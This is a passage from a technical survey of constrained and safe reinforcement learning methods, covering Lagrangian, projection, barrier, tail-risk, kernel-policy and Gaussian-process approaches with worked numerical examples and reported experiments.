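With integral control alone, the cost peaks in round 8, just after λ passes its correct value of 0.6. The cost is still far above the limit, so λ keeps rising and reaches 1.2 by the time the cost is back at 0.25. The agent then becomes too cautious and takes no risk from round 16 to round 19. Meanwhile, λ falls too low, and the cost climbs to 0.50. This simplified learner would keep oscillating forever.

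With the proportional term, λ responds to the excess at once and drops back as the excess shrinks. The cost peaks at 0.45 and stays within 0.01 of the limit from round 15 on. A derivative term can raise λ before the cost exceeds the limit. With K_D = 2, λ would already be 0.22 in round 3, when the cost is 0.24 and rising.

Stooke and colleagues found oscillation or overshoot in most *Safety Gym* tasks under the ordinary rule. They then varied K_I over several orders of magnitude on four tasks, with four runs per setting. The proportional term lowered the total excess cost during training on all four tasks, except at the largest values of K_I, where it made little difference. A large K_I stops the oscillation even without the proportional term, but it makes λ jump between extremes, which lowers the return. The method's drawback is that it has three coefficients to tune, and their best values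 depend on the scale of the reward. Rescaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient largely removed this dependence. Multiplying or dividing all rewards by ten then barely changed the learning curves.

*CSPO* instead calculates the strength of the immediate correction. To first order, the shortest parameter change that removes an excess c has length c/‖b‖, where b is the cost gradient. The method therefore replaces λ in the policy update with

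λ + k · max(0, c)/‖b‖²,

where k, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the excess to remove. For an excess of 0.1 and k = 1, the extra weight is 0.4 if the gradient has length 0.5, but only 0.025 if it has length 2. The correction is strong where cost responds weakly to the parameters, and gentle where a large step would overshoot. It vanishes within the limit, so the constrained problem keeps the same solutions.

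**Closed-form targets.** First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS), the method of Zhang and colleagues, also uses a multiplier but first works out the ideal new policy without regard to the neural network. Given a price λ on cost and a price μ on moving away from the current policy, that target is

π*(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) exp[(A(s,a) − λA_C(s,a))/μ].

Suppose the current policy takes the risky action with probability 0.2 and μ = 0.5. The target probability would be 0.45 with λ = 0 and 0.25 with λ = 0.456. A second step fits the network to the target using ordinary gradients, which avoids CPO's calculations with the matrix H. When cost exceeds the limit, λ rises and the target shifts towards lower-cost actions. Constrained variational policy optimisation (CVPO) has a target of the same form, but uses action values instead of advantages. It solves a small convex problem for both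 multipliers at each update and can reuse data from earlier policies. In both methods, the fitted network may not match the target, so it may violate the constraints even when the target satisfies them.

**Language models.** Learned multipliers are also used to train language models. Ray and colleagues argued that techniques for learning a reward function from human judgements could also learn a cost function. Safe RLHF, a 2023 method of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), does this. Human raters compare pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and each set of comparisons trains a model that scores new answers. The language model then learns to maximise the helpfulness score, while the multiplier λ enforces a limit on the average harm score. Because the limit applies to the average, harmless answers to many ordinary prompts can offset harmful answers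 to a few.

### Projection, switching and barriers

Other methods do without a multiplier that carries over from round to round. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO), split each update in two. The first step ignores cost and improves reward as far as the trust region allows. The second moves to the nearest policy whose estimated cost is within the limit. In the notation used for CPO, the two steps are

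y = √(2δ/q) H⁻¹g, then x = y − max(0, (bᵀy + c)/s) H⁻¹b.

PCPO measures distance by KL divergence, though a variant measures it directly between the parameters. It needs no recovery rule because the projection exists even when no policy in the trust region meets the limit. The final policy may then lie outside the trust region, where the estimates are less reliable. PCPO has the same worst-case bound as CPO if the current policy meets the limit; otherwise δ in the bound becomes δ + c²/(2s), so the bound loosens as the violation grows.

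Constraint-rectified policy optimisation (CRPO), a 2021 method, is simpler still. It takes a step to raise reward if the measured cost is within the limit plus a small tolerance, and a step to lower cost otherwise. It has no penalty weight to tune, but its reward steps ignore how close the cost is to the limit.

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, change the shape of the trust region so that it lies inside the limit. Their method, C-TRPO, adds a barrier to the usual measure of distance between policies. Let m be the remaining slack, d − J_C(π), and let u be the estimated rise in cost. The new policy must satisfy

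D + β[φ(m − u) − φ(m) + φ′(m)u] ≤ δ,

where D is the average KL divergence, β sets the strength of the barrier, and φ is a convex function that becomes infinitely steep as its argument approaches zero. Any policy with u greater than m counts as infinitely far away. With φ(x) = −log x, β = 1 and δ = 0.01, for example, one update can use at most 13.5% of the remaining slack. The experiments used φ(x) = x log x, a milder barrier that stays finite at the limit itself.

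The algorithm would never leave the feasible set if it could calculate the true costs and distances, but it has to estimate them, so it sometimes leaves. It then takes recovery steps like CPO's. To avoid hovering at the boundary, it continues these steps until the cost falls to a set fraction of the limit, which was 80% in the experiments.

The two-parameter example used to explain CPO also shows how these methods differ. Both parameters raise the reward, only the first raises the cost, and the trust region has a radius of 0.2. The table assumes that CRPO takes steps of the same size and allows no tolerance, and that C-TRPO uses x log x with β = 1.

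| Current cost | CPO | PCPO | CRPO | C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 below the limit | (0.05, 0.194) | (0.05, 0.141) | (0.141, 0.141) | (0.009, 0.195) |
| 0.1 above | (−0.1, 0.173) | (−0.1, 0.141) | (−0.2, 0) | (−0.2, 0) |
| 0.3 above | (−0.2, 0) | (−0.3, 0.141) | (−0.2, 0) | (−0.2, 0) |

With 0.05 of slack, CPO and PCPO use all of it, so any underestimate of the cost puts them over the limit. CRPO overshoots the limit by 0.09. C-TRPO moves almost parallel to the limit, and its estimated reward gain is about a sixth smaller than CPO's. PCPO gains less than CPO because it projects after the reward step and does not use the room that the projection frees in the trust region. When the policy starts 0.3 over the limit, PCPO removes the whole estimated excess in one step, but that step is 0.33 long, well outside the trust region's radius of 0.2.

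A barrier can also go into the objective, but this changes the solution. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, subtract −(1/τ) log(d − J_C) from the reward objective and continue the penalty as a straight line near and beyond the limit. (Their method is also abbreviated PCPO but is unrelated to the projection method.) The penalty acts like a multiplier of 1/(τ × slack), with a maximum of τ. With τ = 10, this is 0.2 at a slack of 0.5, 1 at a slack of 0.1, and 10 at or above the limit. In the two-action problem, the agent would stop at a risk of 0.083 and earn 0.45 instead of 0.55. The loss of 0.1 equals 1/τ, the paper's bound for one constraint without its additional exploration bonus. A larger τ reduces the loss but makes the penalty more abrupt.

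Researchers can now run many of these methods from shared code. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* lists CPO, PCPO, FOCOPS and PID-Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO, among others. Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine methods on eight tasks from *Safety Gymnasium*, a newer benchmark in the style of *Safety Gym*. Four tasks involved navigation, and four rewarded a robot for distance while penalising high speed. The researchers trained each method five times on each task, for 10 million steps per run, and measured the final cost and the total excess cost over training.

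C-TRPO ended within the limit, with a return close to the best. CPO ended above the limit, as did the method from *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022), which uses a projection with first-order updates. TRPO-Lagrangian ended within the limit, as it had in 2019, but accumulated much more excess cost during training because it oscillated. P3O, which uses a fixed penalty, had the lowest total excess cost but stayed so far below the limit that it lost reward.

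PCPO had about as little total excess as C-TRPO but was more conservative. PCPO's inventors reported in 2020 that it earned around 15% more reward than earlier methods and had 3.5 times fewer violations, averaged over two robot and two traffic-management tasks. The newer comparison supports their claim about violations more than their claim about reward. Both teams were testing methods they had invented, so small differences in return deserve little weight. The result for CPO is more convincing because Ray and colleagues had found the same weakness on different tasks.

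### Limits on the tail of the cost

All the methods above limit average cost. Trust-region conditional value at risk (TRC), which Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, introduced, limits the average over the worst episodes instead. It assumes that the total cost of an episode follows a normal distribution with mean μ_C and standard deviation σ, in which case

CVaR = μ_C + kσ,

where k depends only on the share of episodes that counts as the worst. For the worst eighth, the share used in the paper, k is about 1.65. Two policies with a mean cost of 10 and standard deviations of 2 and 10 then have tail averages of 13.3 and 26.5. An average-cost limit of 25 would accept both, and a tail limit of 25 would reject the second.

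TRC learns a second value function for the square of the total cost, which it uses to estimate the variance of a new policy's cost from old data. It then solves the same kind of approximate trust-region problem as CPO, with a similar recovery step.

Kim and Oh trained TRC in simulation, then ran it without further training on a Jackal, a small wheeled robot, among real obstacles. It hit nothing in ten episodes, whereas CPO hit an obstacle in four of ten. Another tail-based method, worst-case soft actor-critic, also avoided every obstacle but received a slightly negative reward, compared with 12.5 for TRC. Ten episodes are too few to establish safety, because a robot that crashes in a quarter of its episodes would have about a 6% chance of completing ten without a crash.

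The normal distribution is a risky assumption, because crashes and other rare failures can make the tail much heavier. Tangri and Calliess avoid it in Canary, their 2026 extension of CPO, which limits the probability that an episode's total cost C exceeds d. They use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite mean and variance:

P(C − μ_C ≥ t) ≤ σ²/(σ² + t²), for any t > 0.

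Setting t = d − μ_C and requiring the right-hand side to be at most ε gives the constraint

(1/ε − 1)σ² ≤ (d − μ_C)², with μ_C ≤ d.

For ε = 0.02, the Cantelli constraint requires the limit to be at least seven standard deviations above the mean, while a normal distribution would need only about two. The constraint can therefore be much stricter than necessary. In the two-action problem with d = 0.25, a 2% chance of exceeding the limit corresponds to p = 0.02, but the Cantelli constraint allows p to be only about 0.0013.

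In return, the constraint is easier to estimate. In a batch of 100 episodes, an estimate of the average over the worst 2% depends mainly on two episodes, and a count of violations may be zero. The mean and variance use every episode that has any cost. Tangri and Calliess show that the relative noise in the other two estimates grows as the permitted or actual violation probability shrinks, while the noise in their mean and variance estimates stays bounded if costs are common. This advantage disappears when most episodes have no cost.

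Tests of the method used ε = 0.02 and 30 training runs per task. EcoAnt is a running robot with a limited battery, PointGoal is a navigation task with hazards, and IcyLake is a small grid with slippery squares. The table gives the average violation probability and return over the second half of training.

| Task | Canary | CPO with a limit on the tail average | CPO with a limit on violation probability |
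|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 0.2%, return 81 | 3.8%, return 123 | 3.0%, return 203 |
| PointGoal | 1.1%, return 4.0 | 1.5%, return 6.4 | 6.0%, return 12.1 |
| IcyLake | 1.6%, return 0.67 | 2.0%, return 0.93 | 4.1%, return 0.96 |

Canary met the 2% target in every EcoAnt run and in 87% of runs on the other two tasks, but it always earned less reward than both versions of CPO. Unconstrained PPO earned 1,321 on EcoAnt. On PointGoal, the tail-average version of CPO also met the target in 87% of runs and earned more than Canary, so Canary's advantage there is small.

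No run in EcoAnt or PointGoal satisfied the Cantelli constraint by the end. The constraint requires the limit to be seven standard deviations above the mean, but it was typically 6.1 above in EcoAnt and 5.0 in PointGoal. Most runs still met the 2% target because the inequality allows for worse distributions than the ones that occurred. These results also show that a normal approximation can greatly underestimate the probability of a violation. At 6.1 standard deviations, it predicts a probability of around one in a billion, about two million times lower than the real rate in EcoAnt.

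Tail limits protect against bad luck in the training environment, such as an unfavourable layout or an unlucky choice of action, but not against an adversary who can change the distribution of costs. Suppose a robot's policy has a mean cost of 10, a standard deviation of 2 and a limit of 24. Cantelli's inequality puts the chance of exceeding the limit at no more than 2%. If someone tampers with the robot's sensors and the mean rises to 20, that bound no longer applies, because it was calculated from the mean measured in training. With the new mean, the same inequality allows a chance of up to 20%, even if the standard deviation stays the same.

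A limit on CVaR covers one restricted kind of adversary. The average cost over the worst eighth of episodes equals the highest mean cost an adversary could produce by making some episodes up to eight times as frequent and others rarer. Mean cost therefore stays within the limit if bad layouts become somewhat more common than in training. The limit gives no protection against episodes that could not have happened in training, such as a false sensor reading steering the robot into a wall.

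## What changes when the policy is built from kernel functions?

The methods compared so far work with almost any policy that is differentiable in its parameters, and in practice that policy is nearly always a neural network. A kernel policy is a weighted sum of kernel functions, each a bump centred on one state. The cost limit stays the same, but the learner can change its behaviour in one region of the state space with little effect elsewhere, and it is easier to prove what training converges to.

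### A function made of bumps

A reproducing kernel κ(x, y) measures how similar two points are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, also known as a radial basis function:

κ(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)).

The kernel κ(x, x′) equals 1 when the points x and x′ coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width σ. With x fixed, κ(x, ·) is a bump centred at x. Adding bumps with different weights gives more complicated functions.

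Suppose a robot drives along a corridor, where the state s is its distance from the door in metres and h(s) is its sideways speed. The function h has centres at 1, 2 and 3 metres with weights 1, 2 and −1, and σ = 0.5. Neighbouring centres then have a similarity of 0.135, so h(2) = 0.135 + 2 − 0.135 = 2.

| Distance s | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways speed h(s) | 1.27 | 2.00 | 0.62 | −0.73 | 0.00 |

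Changing the last weight from −1 to −2 lowers h(3) by 1, h(2) by 0.14 and h(1) by only 0.0003. In a neural network, by contrast, changing one weight can alter the output everywhere.

All such sums, together with their limits, form the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The inner product of two bumps in this space is the similarity of their centres, κ(x, y), and the rule extends to sums of bumps. It follows that

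⟨h, κ(s, ·)⟩ = h(s),

which is the reproducing property: the value of h at s is its inner product with the bump at s. The space also has a norm, whose square is the sum of wᵢwⱼκ(cᵢ, cⱼ) over all pairs of centres. For the corridor function the norm is 2.45. Each bump has norm 1, so |h(s)| can never exceed the norm of h. Two functions that are close in norm are therefore close at every state, which makes it possible to simplify a policy and know how much its actions can change.

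### Learning by adding centres

*Stochastic Policy Gradient Ascent in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Paternain, Bazerque and colleagues, 2018) uses such a function, h, as the mean of a random policy. In state s, the agent's action is h(s) plus Gaussian noise with covariance Σ.

To update the policy, the agent runs it for a random number of steps and stops in some state s. It draws an action a and also considers the mirror-image action ā, which lies equally far from h(s) on the other side. It estimates the return Q̂ from each, then sets

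h ← h + w κ(s, ·), where w = η/(2(1−γ)) · (Q̂(s,a) − Q̂(s,ā)) Σ⁻¹(a − h(s)).

The update adds one bump at s, which pulls the mean action towards the better of the two actions tried. In the corridor, suppose the robot stops at 2.5 metres, where h is 0.62, and tries speeds of 1.12 and 0.12, with estimated returns of 8 and 6. With a noise variance of 0.25, γ = 0.95 and η = 0.005, the new bump has weight 0.2. It raises the speed by 0.2 at 2.5 metres, by 0.12 at 2 and 3 metres, and by 0.002 at 1 metre. (The paper also multiplies Q̂ by 1 − γ, which only rescales η.) Both trials start from the same state, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but awkward on a real robot.

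Each update adds a centre, so 50,000 updates would leave a policy with 50,000 centres. The researchers limit this growth with kernel orthogonal matching pursuit. After each update, the algorithm calculates how far h would move in norm if each centre were deleted and the other weights refitted by least squares. It deletes the centre whose removal moves h least and repeats until the next deletion would exceed a set budget. In the corridor, deleting the new centre and raising the weights at 2 and 3 metres by about 0.11 each moves h by 0.12 in norm. If the budget is 0.15, the algorithm deletes the centre, and no mean action changes by more than 0.12.

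Without pruning, and with suitably shrinking steps, the policy converges with probability one to a stationary point of the expected reward. With pruning and a fixed step size, the gradient comes within a set distance of zero, and the number of centres stays bounded. But a stationary point may be a poor policy. In one test, a car had to rock back and forth in a valley to build up speed, but it was penalised for using force, so standing still was a local optimum. To avoid it, the researchers started training with two hand-placed centres. The final policy had 40 centres, while a policy for balancing a pole on a cart, a task with four state variables instead of two, had 120.

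### From a safety probability to a cost limit

The 2018 algorithm has no safety constraint. Paternain and colleagues add one in their 2019 paper on safe policies, requiring the agent to stay in a safe set for a whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. This constraint is difficult to handle because the standard policy gradient formula applies to sums of rewards or costs over time, and the probability is not such a sum.

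They therefore constrain the average, over the N steps of an episode, of the probability of being safe at each step. Setting this average to 1 − δ would be far too weak. With δ = 0.1 and N = 100, a policy could spend ten steps of every episode in the unsafe region and still comply, although none of its episodes would be safe. Theorem 1 of the paper instead requires

average safety probability ≥ 1 − δ/N,

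which is 0.999 in this case. In the language of cost limits, each unsafe step costs 1 and d = 0.1. The chance of any violation cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so at least 90% of episodes are safe throughout.

The requirement is conservative because it counts every unsafe step rather than every episode with a violation. If the agent typically stays in the unsafe region for ten steps, an average of 0.999 allows violations in only 1% of episodes, so a designer who wanted 90% of episodes to be safe has to make 99% of them safe. The difference is small when violations are brief and scattered. If the agent were unsafe at each step independently with probability 0.001, 9.5% of episodes would contain a violation.

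A strict requirement may also have no solution. The theorem guarantees a feasible policy only if the class of policies contains one that is safe for the whole episode with probability 1 − δ/N, which is 99.9% here.

Discounting makes the requirement even stricter. For a task with no fixed end, Theorem 2 guarantees safety up to a chosen time T if the discounted average is at least 1 − γᵀ(1 − γ)δ. For γ = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and the same 100 steps, this minimum is 0.99997.

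### Why the penalised problem has the same value

When safety is expressed as a cumulative constraint, the learner can use a Lagrange multiplier. The problem is not convex, so in general the best penalised value could be higher than the best value a feasible policy can achieve. This difference is called the duality gap. Theorem 3 shows that the gap is zero if the rewards are bounded and at least one policy strictly satisfies the constraints.

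The proof concerns the curve of best reward against the cost limit. If a coin toss before each episode decides which of the best policies for two different limits to follow, the expected reward and cost both lie halfway between those of the two policies. The best reward at the halfway limit must be at least this high, so the curve is concave, meaning that it never dips below a straight line between two of its points.

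A coin toss requires the agent to remember the result, but an ordinary policy can match its averages. Let ρ₁(s,a) and ρ₂(s,a) be the discounted shares of time that the two policies spend in state s taking action a, and let ρ₁(s) and ρ₂(s) be the totals over actions. The policy

π(a|s) = [ρ₁(s,a) + ρ₂(s,a)] / [ρ₁(s) + ρ₂(s)]

has shares exactly halfway between them, and hence the same expected reward and cost as the coin toss.

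Solving the penalised problem for a given λ means finding the lowest line of slope λ that lies on or above the curve. The problem's value is the height of that line at the limit d. If the curve is concave, the line touches it at d for some λ, so the penalised and constrained values agree. If the curve had a dip at d, the line would touch it on either side and pass above it at d. This argument assumes a single environment and can fail in robust problems where one policy faces several.

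This proof allows every possible policy, whereas a learner searches only those that its parameters can express. Paternain and colleagues call a parametrisation ε-universal if, for any policy, it contains another whose action probabilities differ by at most ε in total at every state. This is the precise meaning of "rich enough". Theorem 4 then bounds the loss in the penalised value by

(B + Λ) ε/(1 − γ),

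where B is the largest absolute reward per step and Λ is the sum of the multipliers in a slightly stricter problem. With γ = 0.95, B = 1, Λ = 2 and ε = 0.0005, the loss is at most 0.03, while the largest possible return is 20. High safety levels demand an accurate parametrisation, because the stricter problem raises the required average by ε. If the requirement is already 0.999, any ε above 0.001 would push it past 1, and the bound would no longer apply.

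The paper cites results showing that radial basis functions, RKHSs and deep networks can approximate a very wide class of functions to any accuracy. The Gaussian kernel has this property because narrow enough bumps, placed densely enough, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. In the paper's experiment, however, kernels represent only the mean action, and the noise has a fixed Gaussian shape. Such a policy cannot reproduce one that passes an obstacle on the left or the right with equal probability. A Gaussian centred between the two directions would make going straight ahead the most likely action. The policy in the experiment is therefore not ε-universal for small ε, however many centres it has.

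To meet the definition, kernels would have to represent the action probabilities themselves. Mazoure, Doan and colleagues do this for already trained policies in *Representation of Reinforcement Learning Policies in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2020). They write π(a|s) as a weighted sum of basis functions of the state and action, keep the first K terms, and bound the resulting change in return. They also show that, under certain conditions, dropping the remaining terms makes the expected return vary less between starting points. They call a policy with this low variance "robust".

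The convergence result for the multipliers also assumes that, for every λ, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm comes within a fixed distance of the best penalised reward. Zero duality gap makes it easy to search for λ, but it does not help find a policy.

### The navigation experiment

Paternain and colleagues tested the method on an agent that moves in a 10 × 10 square. It has to reach a goal near one corner while avoiding five obstacles, and its reward is minus the squared distance to the goal. The mean velocity is a sum of Gaussian bumps with σ = 0.5, centred on a fixed grid of 41 × 41 = 1,681 points spaced 0.25 apart. Training changes only the weights of the bumps. Each obstacle has its own multiplier and its own constraint, with a required safety of 0.999.

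The average safety for every obstacle reached the target after about 10,000 of the 40,000 training iterations, and the reward levelled off after about 25,000. The final multipliers ranged from 1.128 for a round obstacle in the middle, which is easy to avoid, to 2.835 for a rectangular one near the goal. When the researchers removed one obstacle at a time and retrained the agent, the reward rose most without the rectangle and least without the round obstacle, as expected from their multipliers.

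They also tried using a single fixed weight for all five obstacles. With a weight of 1.128, the agent never reached the required safety. With 2.835, it was safe but earned less reward than with separate weights. These results are good evidence that the method finds useful weights. The evidence for 99.9% safety is weaker, because they evaluated each policy 500 times, and a policy that hits an obstacle on 0.5% of its trips would have about an 8% chance of completing all 500 without a collision.

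If 0.999 is the required discounted average, Theorem 2 also gives less than the number suggests. With γ = 0.95, it guarantees 90% safety from each obstacle for only the first 31 steps. (Anyone implementing the method should note a wrong sign in the pseudocode of the stochastic version, which raises a multiplier when the agent is safer than required.)

### Constraining the probability directly

Four years later, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the conversion to a cumulative cost is unnecessary. Let G equal 1 if every state in an episode is safe and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the safety probability is

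E[ G · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ],

so the learner makes all the actions of a safe episode more likely. The formula looks like the usual policy gradient, with one difference. An action normally gets credit only for later rewards, but here a single unsafe step, early or late, removes the credit for the whole episode. If a new policy is safe in one episode out of a hundred, the other 99 contribute nothing to the estimate.

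A second version of the estimate reduces this waste. At each step, it replaces G with the estimated probability of staying safe until the end, provided the agent has been safe so far, so the steps before a violation still contribute. In the navigation test, this probability was estimated from the distance to the nearest obstacle, so the learner had to know where the obstacles were.

They also show that the cumulative version loses at most λ̂δ(N − 1)/N in reward, where λ̂ is its optimal multiplier. For δ = 0.1 and N = 100 steps, this is 0.099λ̂. The bound is small when safety is easy to achieve but can be large when it is hard.

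Their navigation policy had 441 kernel centres, and the task had a required safety of 0.95 and episodes of about 20 steps. Both versions of the gradient reached the target over 250,000 training episodes, but the second did so faster and with less variation between runs. In a separate comparison with fixed penalty weights, the direct constraint earned more reward than the cumulative one at the same level of safety, as the theory predicts.

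Three further tests used neural networks. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft has to land gently, and the constraint kept its speed below 0.9 throughout. The other two were *Safety Gym* tasks.

| Constraint | Lunar Lander: safety | PointGoal1: safety, return | CarGoal1: safety, return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 80.6%, 14.8 | 79.9%, 17.7 |
| Cumulative | 89.0% | 89.4%, 5.6 | 89.4%, 7.9 |
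| Direct, second version | 95.3% | 94.3%, 6.8 | 99.1%, 14.6 |

The direct constraint did better in all three tasks, but the Lunar Lander result does not show that the cumulative version is too conservative. The target was 95%, and a policy that satisfied the strict average of 1 − δ/N would have been at least that safe. The cumulative policy reached only 89.0%, so it either had a looser limit or failed to meet the limit it had. The *Safety Gym* results also varied widely. In PointGoal1, the standard deviation of the return was about as large as the return under both constraints.

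### Fixing actions at chosen states

Kernels can also help control a neural network. In *Constrained Policy Gradient Method for Safe and Fast Reinforcement Learning*, Varga, Kulcsár and Haghir Chehreghani (2021) use the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step at one input changes the network's output at another. It is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the parameters at the two inputs. For a very wide network and small steps, this kernel hardly changes during training, so the learner can predict the effect of an update before making it.

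This method constrains action probabilities rather than a cost. The designer picks certain states and prescribes the probability of an action in each, such as a 95% chance of pushing the cart left when the pole leans left. Before each update, the algorithm calculates how the recorded episode would change those probabilities. It then adds the chosen states to the training data, with artificial returns that correct the difference from the prescribed values.

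For example, suppose an action has probability 0.6, the designer wants 0.95, and the recorded episode would lower it by 0.05. The artificial return then has to raise the probability by 0.40, so if the kernel predicts a rise of 0.05 per unit of return, the return must be 8. With several states, each return also affects the probabilities in the other states, so the algorithm solves a system of linear equations. For requirements of the form "at least 95%", it solves a quadratic programme to find the returns with the smallest sum of squares that satisfy every requirement.

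For the cart and pole, the researchers constrained 18 states: nine cart positions, each with the pole leaning left or right. The agent learned to balance the pole within a few episodes, mostly because the constraints already specify which way to push. In Lunar Lander, the constraints covered descent speed and tilt. The agent landed successfully after a few episodes, but after 500 its average score was just below the pass mark of 200. An unconstrained method took about ten times as long to learn and ended with a slightly higher score. Varga and colleagues attribute such shortfalls to imperfect constraints, which the agent obeys even where another action would be better.

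The prediction is most accurate when updates are small. In an unconstrained test with a learning rate of 0.001, the error was about 0.05%. The linear approximation is least reliable early in training, when the policy is far from the prescribed probabilities and the artificial returns have to be large. The method also gives no guarantee for states between the chosen ones, although a smooth policy is expected to act similarly nearby.

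### When the agent cannot observe the state

All these methods assume that the agent observes the full state. When it does not, the usual approach is to track a probability distribution over the hidden states, which is hard to compute when the states are continuous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Tensor Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by using a predictive state representation, which describes the agent's situation by the probabilities of future observations, given the history so far and a planned sequence of actions.

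There can be infinitely many such sequences, so the method represents the distribution over them as a single point in an RKHS. It uses separate kernels for histories, actions and observations, and combines their spaces with a tensor product into one that covers every combination. The expected reward and cost over the next few steps are then inner products. After each new observation, the method updates the representation using a kernel version of Bayes' rule.

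The constraint is a limit on expected cost over a finite horizon. The formal goal is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy earns within ε of the best reward and exceeds the cost limit by no more than ε. This is weaker than the safety "almost surely" that Cheng and colleagues promise in the abstract. They state that the number of samples needed grows only polynomially, provided the observations contain enough information to recover the distribution of hidden states.

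### Centres, dimensions and disturbances

Kernel policies scale badly if their centres form a grid. The 2023 navigation policy has 21 centres along each axis, or 441 in two dimensions. The same spacing would take about 194,000 centres in four dimensions and 86 million in six. Prescribing actions on a grid has the same problem, and the computation needed to solve for the artificial returns grows with the cube of the number of constrained states. Pruning helps by keeping centres only where the agent goes and where they make a difference. The pole-balancing policy needed just 120 centres in four dimensions, but that is an easy task, and these papers use neural networks for anything much harder.

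None of the experiments described here tests a policy against an adversary. They measure safety in the same environment and with the same accurate observations as in training. Even so, the norm of a kernel policy does limit the effect of a false observation. If the agent mistakes s for s′, its mean action changes by at most

‖h‖ √(2 − 2κ(s, s′)).

In the corridor, where the norm is 2.45, an error of 0.1 metres can change the sideways speed by at most 0.49. This bound applies to the action, not the cost, and a small change of action next to an obstacle may cause a collision.

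The sparseness that makes these policies manageable may also be a weakness. Far from every centre, the mean action is close to zero, as it is at 5 metres in the corridor, whether or not that is safe. Mazoure and colleagues let their pruned policy act at random in states that the original policy rarely or never visited. This does little harm while the agent stays in familiar states, but a disturbance may push it into the unfamiliar ones.

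## What do Gaussian processes contribute to safe learning?

A kernel policy outputs an action even in states far from all its centres, without indicating that it has no data there. A Gaussian process uses the same kernels but attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, and the uncertainty grows with distance from the data. A learner can use this uncertainty to avoid trying anything whose cost might plausibly exceed the limit. It can therefore stay within the limit during training, which Lagrangian methods typically cannot.

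### Predicting a cost and its uncertainty

Before there are any data, a Gaussian process treats the value of an unknown function at each point as a Gaussian random variable, usually with mean zero. The kernel κ gives the covariance between the values at two points, so nearby points have similar values. Let y hold the n values observed so far, K the similarities among the n observed points, and k(x) the similarities between those points and a new point x. If the observation noise has variance v, the prediction at x has mean and variance

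m(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + vI)⁻¹y,

σ²(x) = κ(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + vI)⁻¹k(x).

A Gaussian process's posterior mean is a weighted sum of kernel functions, like a kernel policy. Its variance at x is κ(x, x) before any observations and shrinks when x is similar to points already observed.

Suppose a warehouse robot has one setting, its top speed, and a cost limit of 1 per episode. Its average cost was 0.2 at 1 m/s and 0.5 at 2 m/s. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1 m/s and noise variance v = 0.01, the matrix K + vI has 1.01 on the diagonal and 0.607 off it. This gives the kernels centred on the two observed speeds weights of −0.155 and 0.588. A speed of 1.5 m/s has a similarity of 0.882 to both observed speeds, so its predicted cost is 0.882 × (−0.155 + 0.588) = 0.38, with a variance of 0.036, or a standard deviation of 0.19.

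The safety test uses an upper confidence bound, u(x) = m(x) + βσ(x), and allows a speed only if u(x) ≤ d. With β = 2:

| Speed (m/s) | Mean | Standard deviation | Upper bound | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.76 | yes |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.69 | yes |
| 2.25 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.93 | yes |
| 2.5 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 1.28 | no |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 1.83 | no |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 2.01 | no |

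Relying on the mean alone would be dangerous, because it falls at high speeds, where it is far from the data and returns to the prior value of zero. The test rejects those speeds only because the prior standard deviation is 1. If it were 0.4, the upper bound at 5 m/s would be about 0.8, and the test would allow the robot to go straight to that speed.

The right β depends on how irregular the cost function may be. Berkenkamp (2019), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, uses a result that holds for any function whose norm in the kernel's RKHS is at most B. With probability at least 1 − δ, the function stays within βσ(x) of the mean at every point and after every observation, if

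β = B + 4√v · √(g + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

Here g measures how much information the observations give about the function, and equals half the logarithm of the determinant of I + K/v. For the robot with B = 1 and δ = 0.05, g is 4.4 and β is 2.16. With B = 3, β would be 4.16, and the test would reject 2.25 m/s. No amount of data can confirm that B is large enough, although data may show that it is too small.

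### What the process can model

Published methods differ mainly in which function the Gaussian process represents. Some use it to model the dynamics, meaning how the state changes after each action, so that a learner can predict what a policy will do before running it. *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models* (Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts, 2017) and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) both take this approach. Other methods model how a policy's settings affect its total reward and cost, without modelling the dynamics, as in the robot example.

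A Gaussian process can also model safety costs at individual states and actions. *Safety-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning via Online Gaussian Process Estimation* (Fan and Li, 2019) uses a neural network to estimate the future safety cost and a Gaussian process to model how that estimate changes from one step to the next. The learner then favours actions after which the expected future cost falls. The confidence bound assumes observations with bounded noise, but the observations here are outputs of a network that is still learning. The method also discards observations outside an expected range, which may make the estimates look more reliable than they are.

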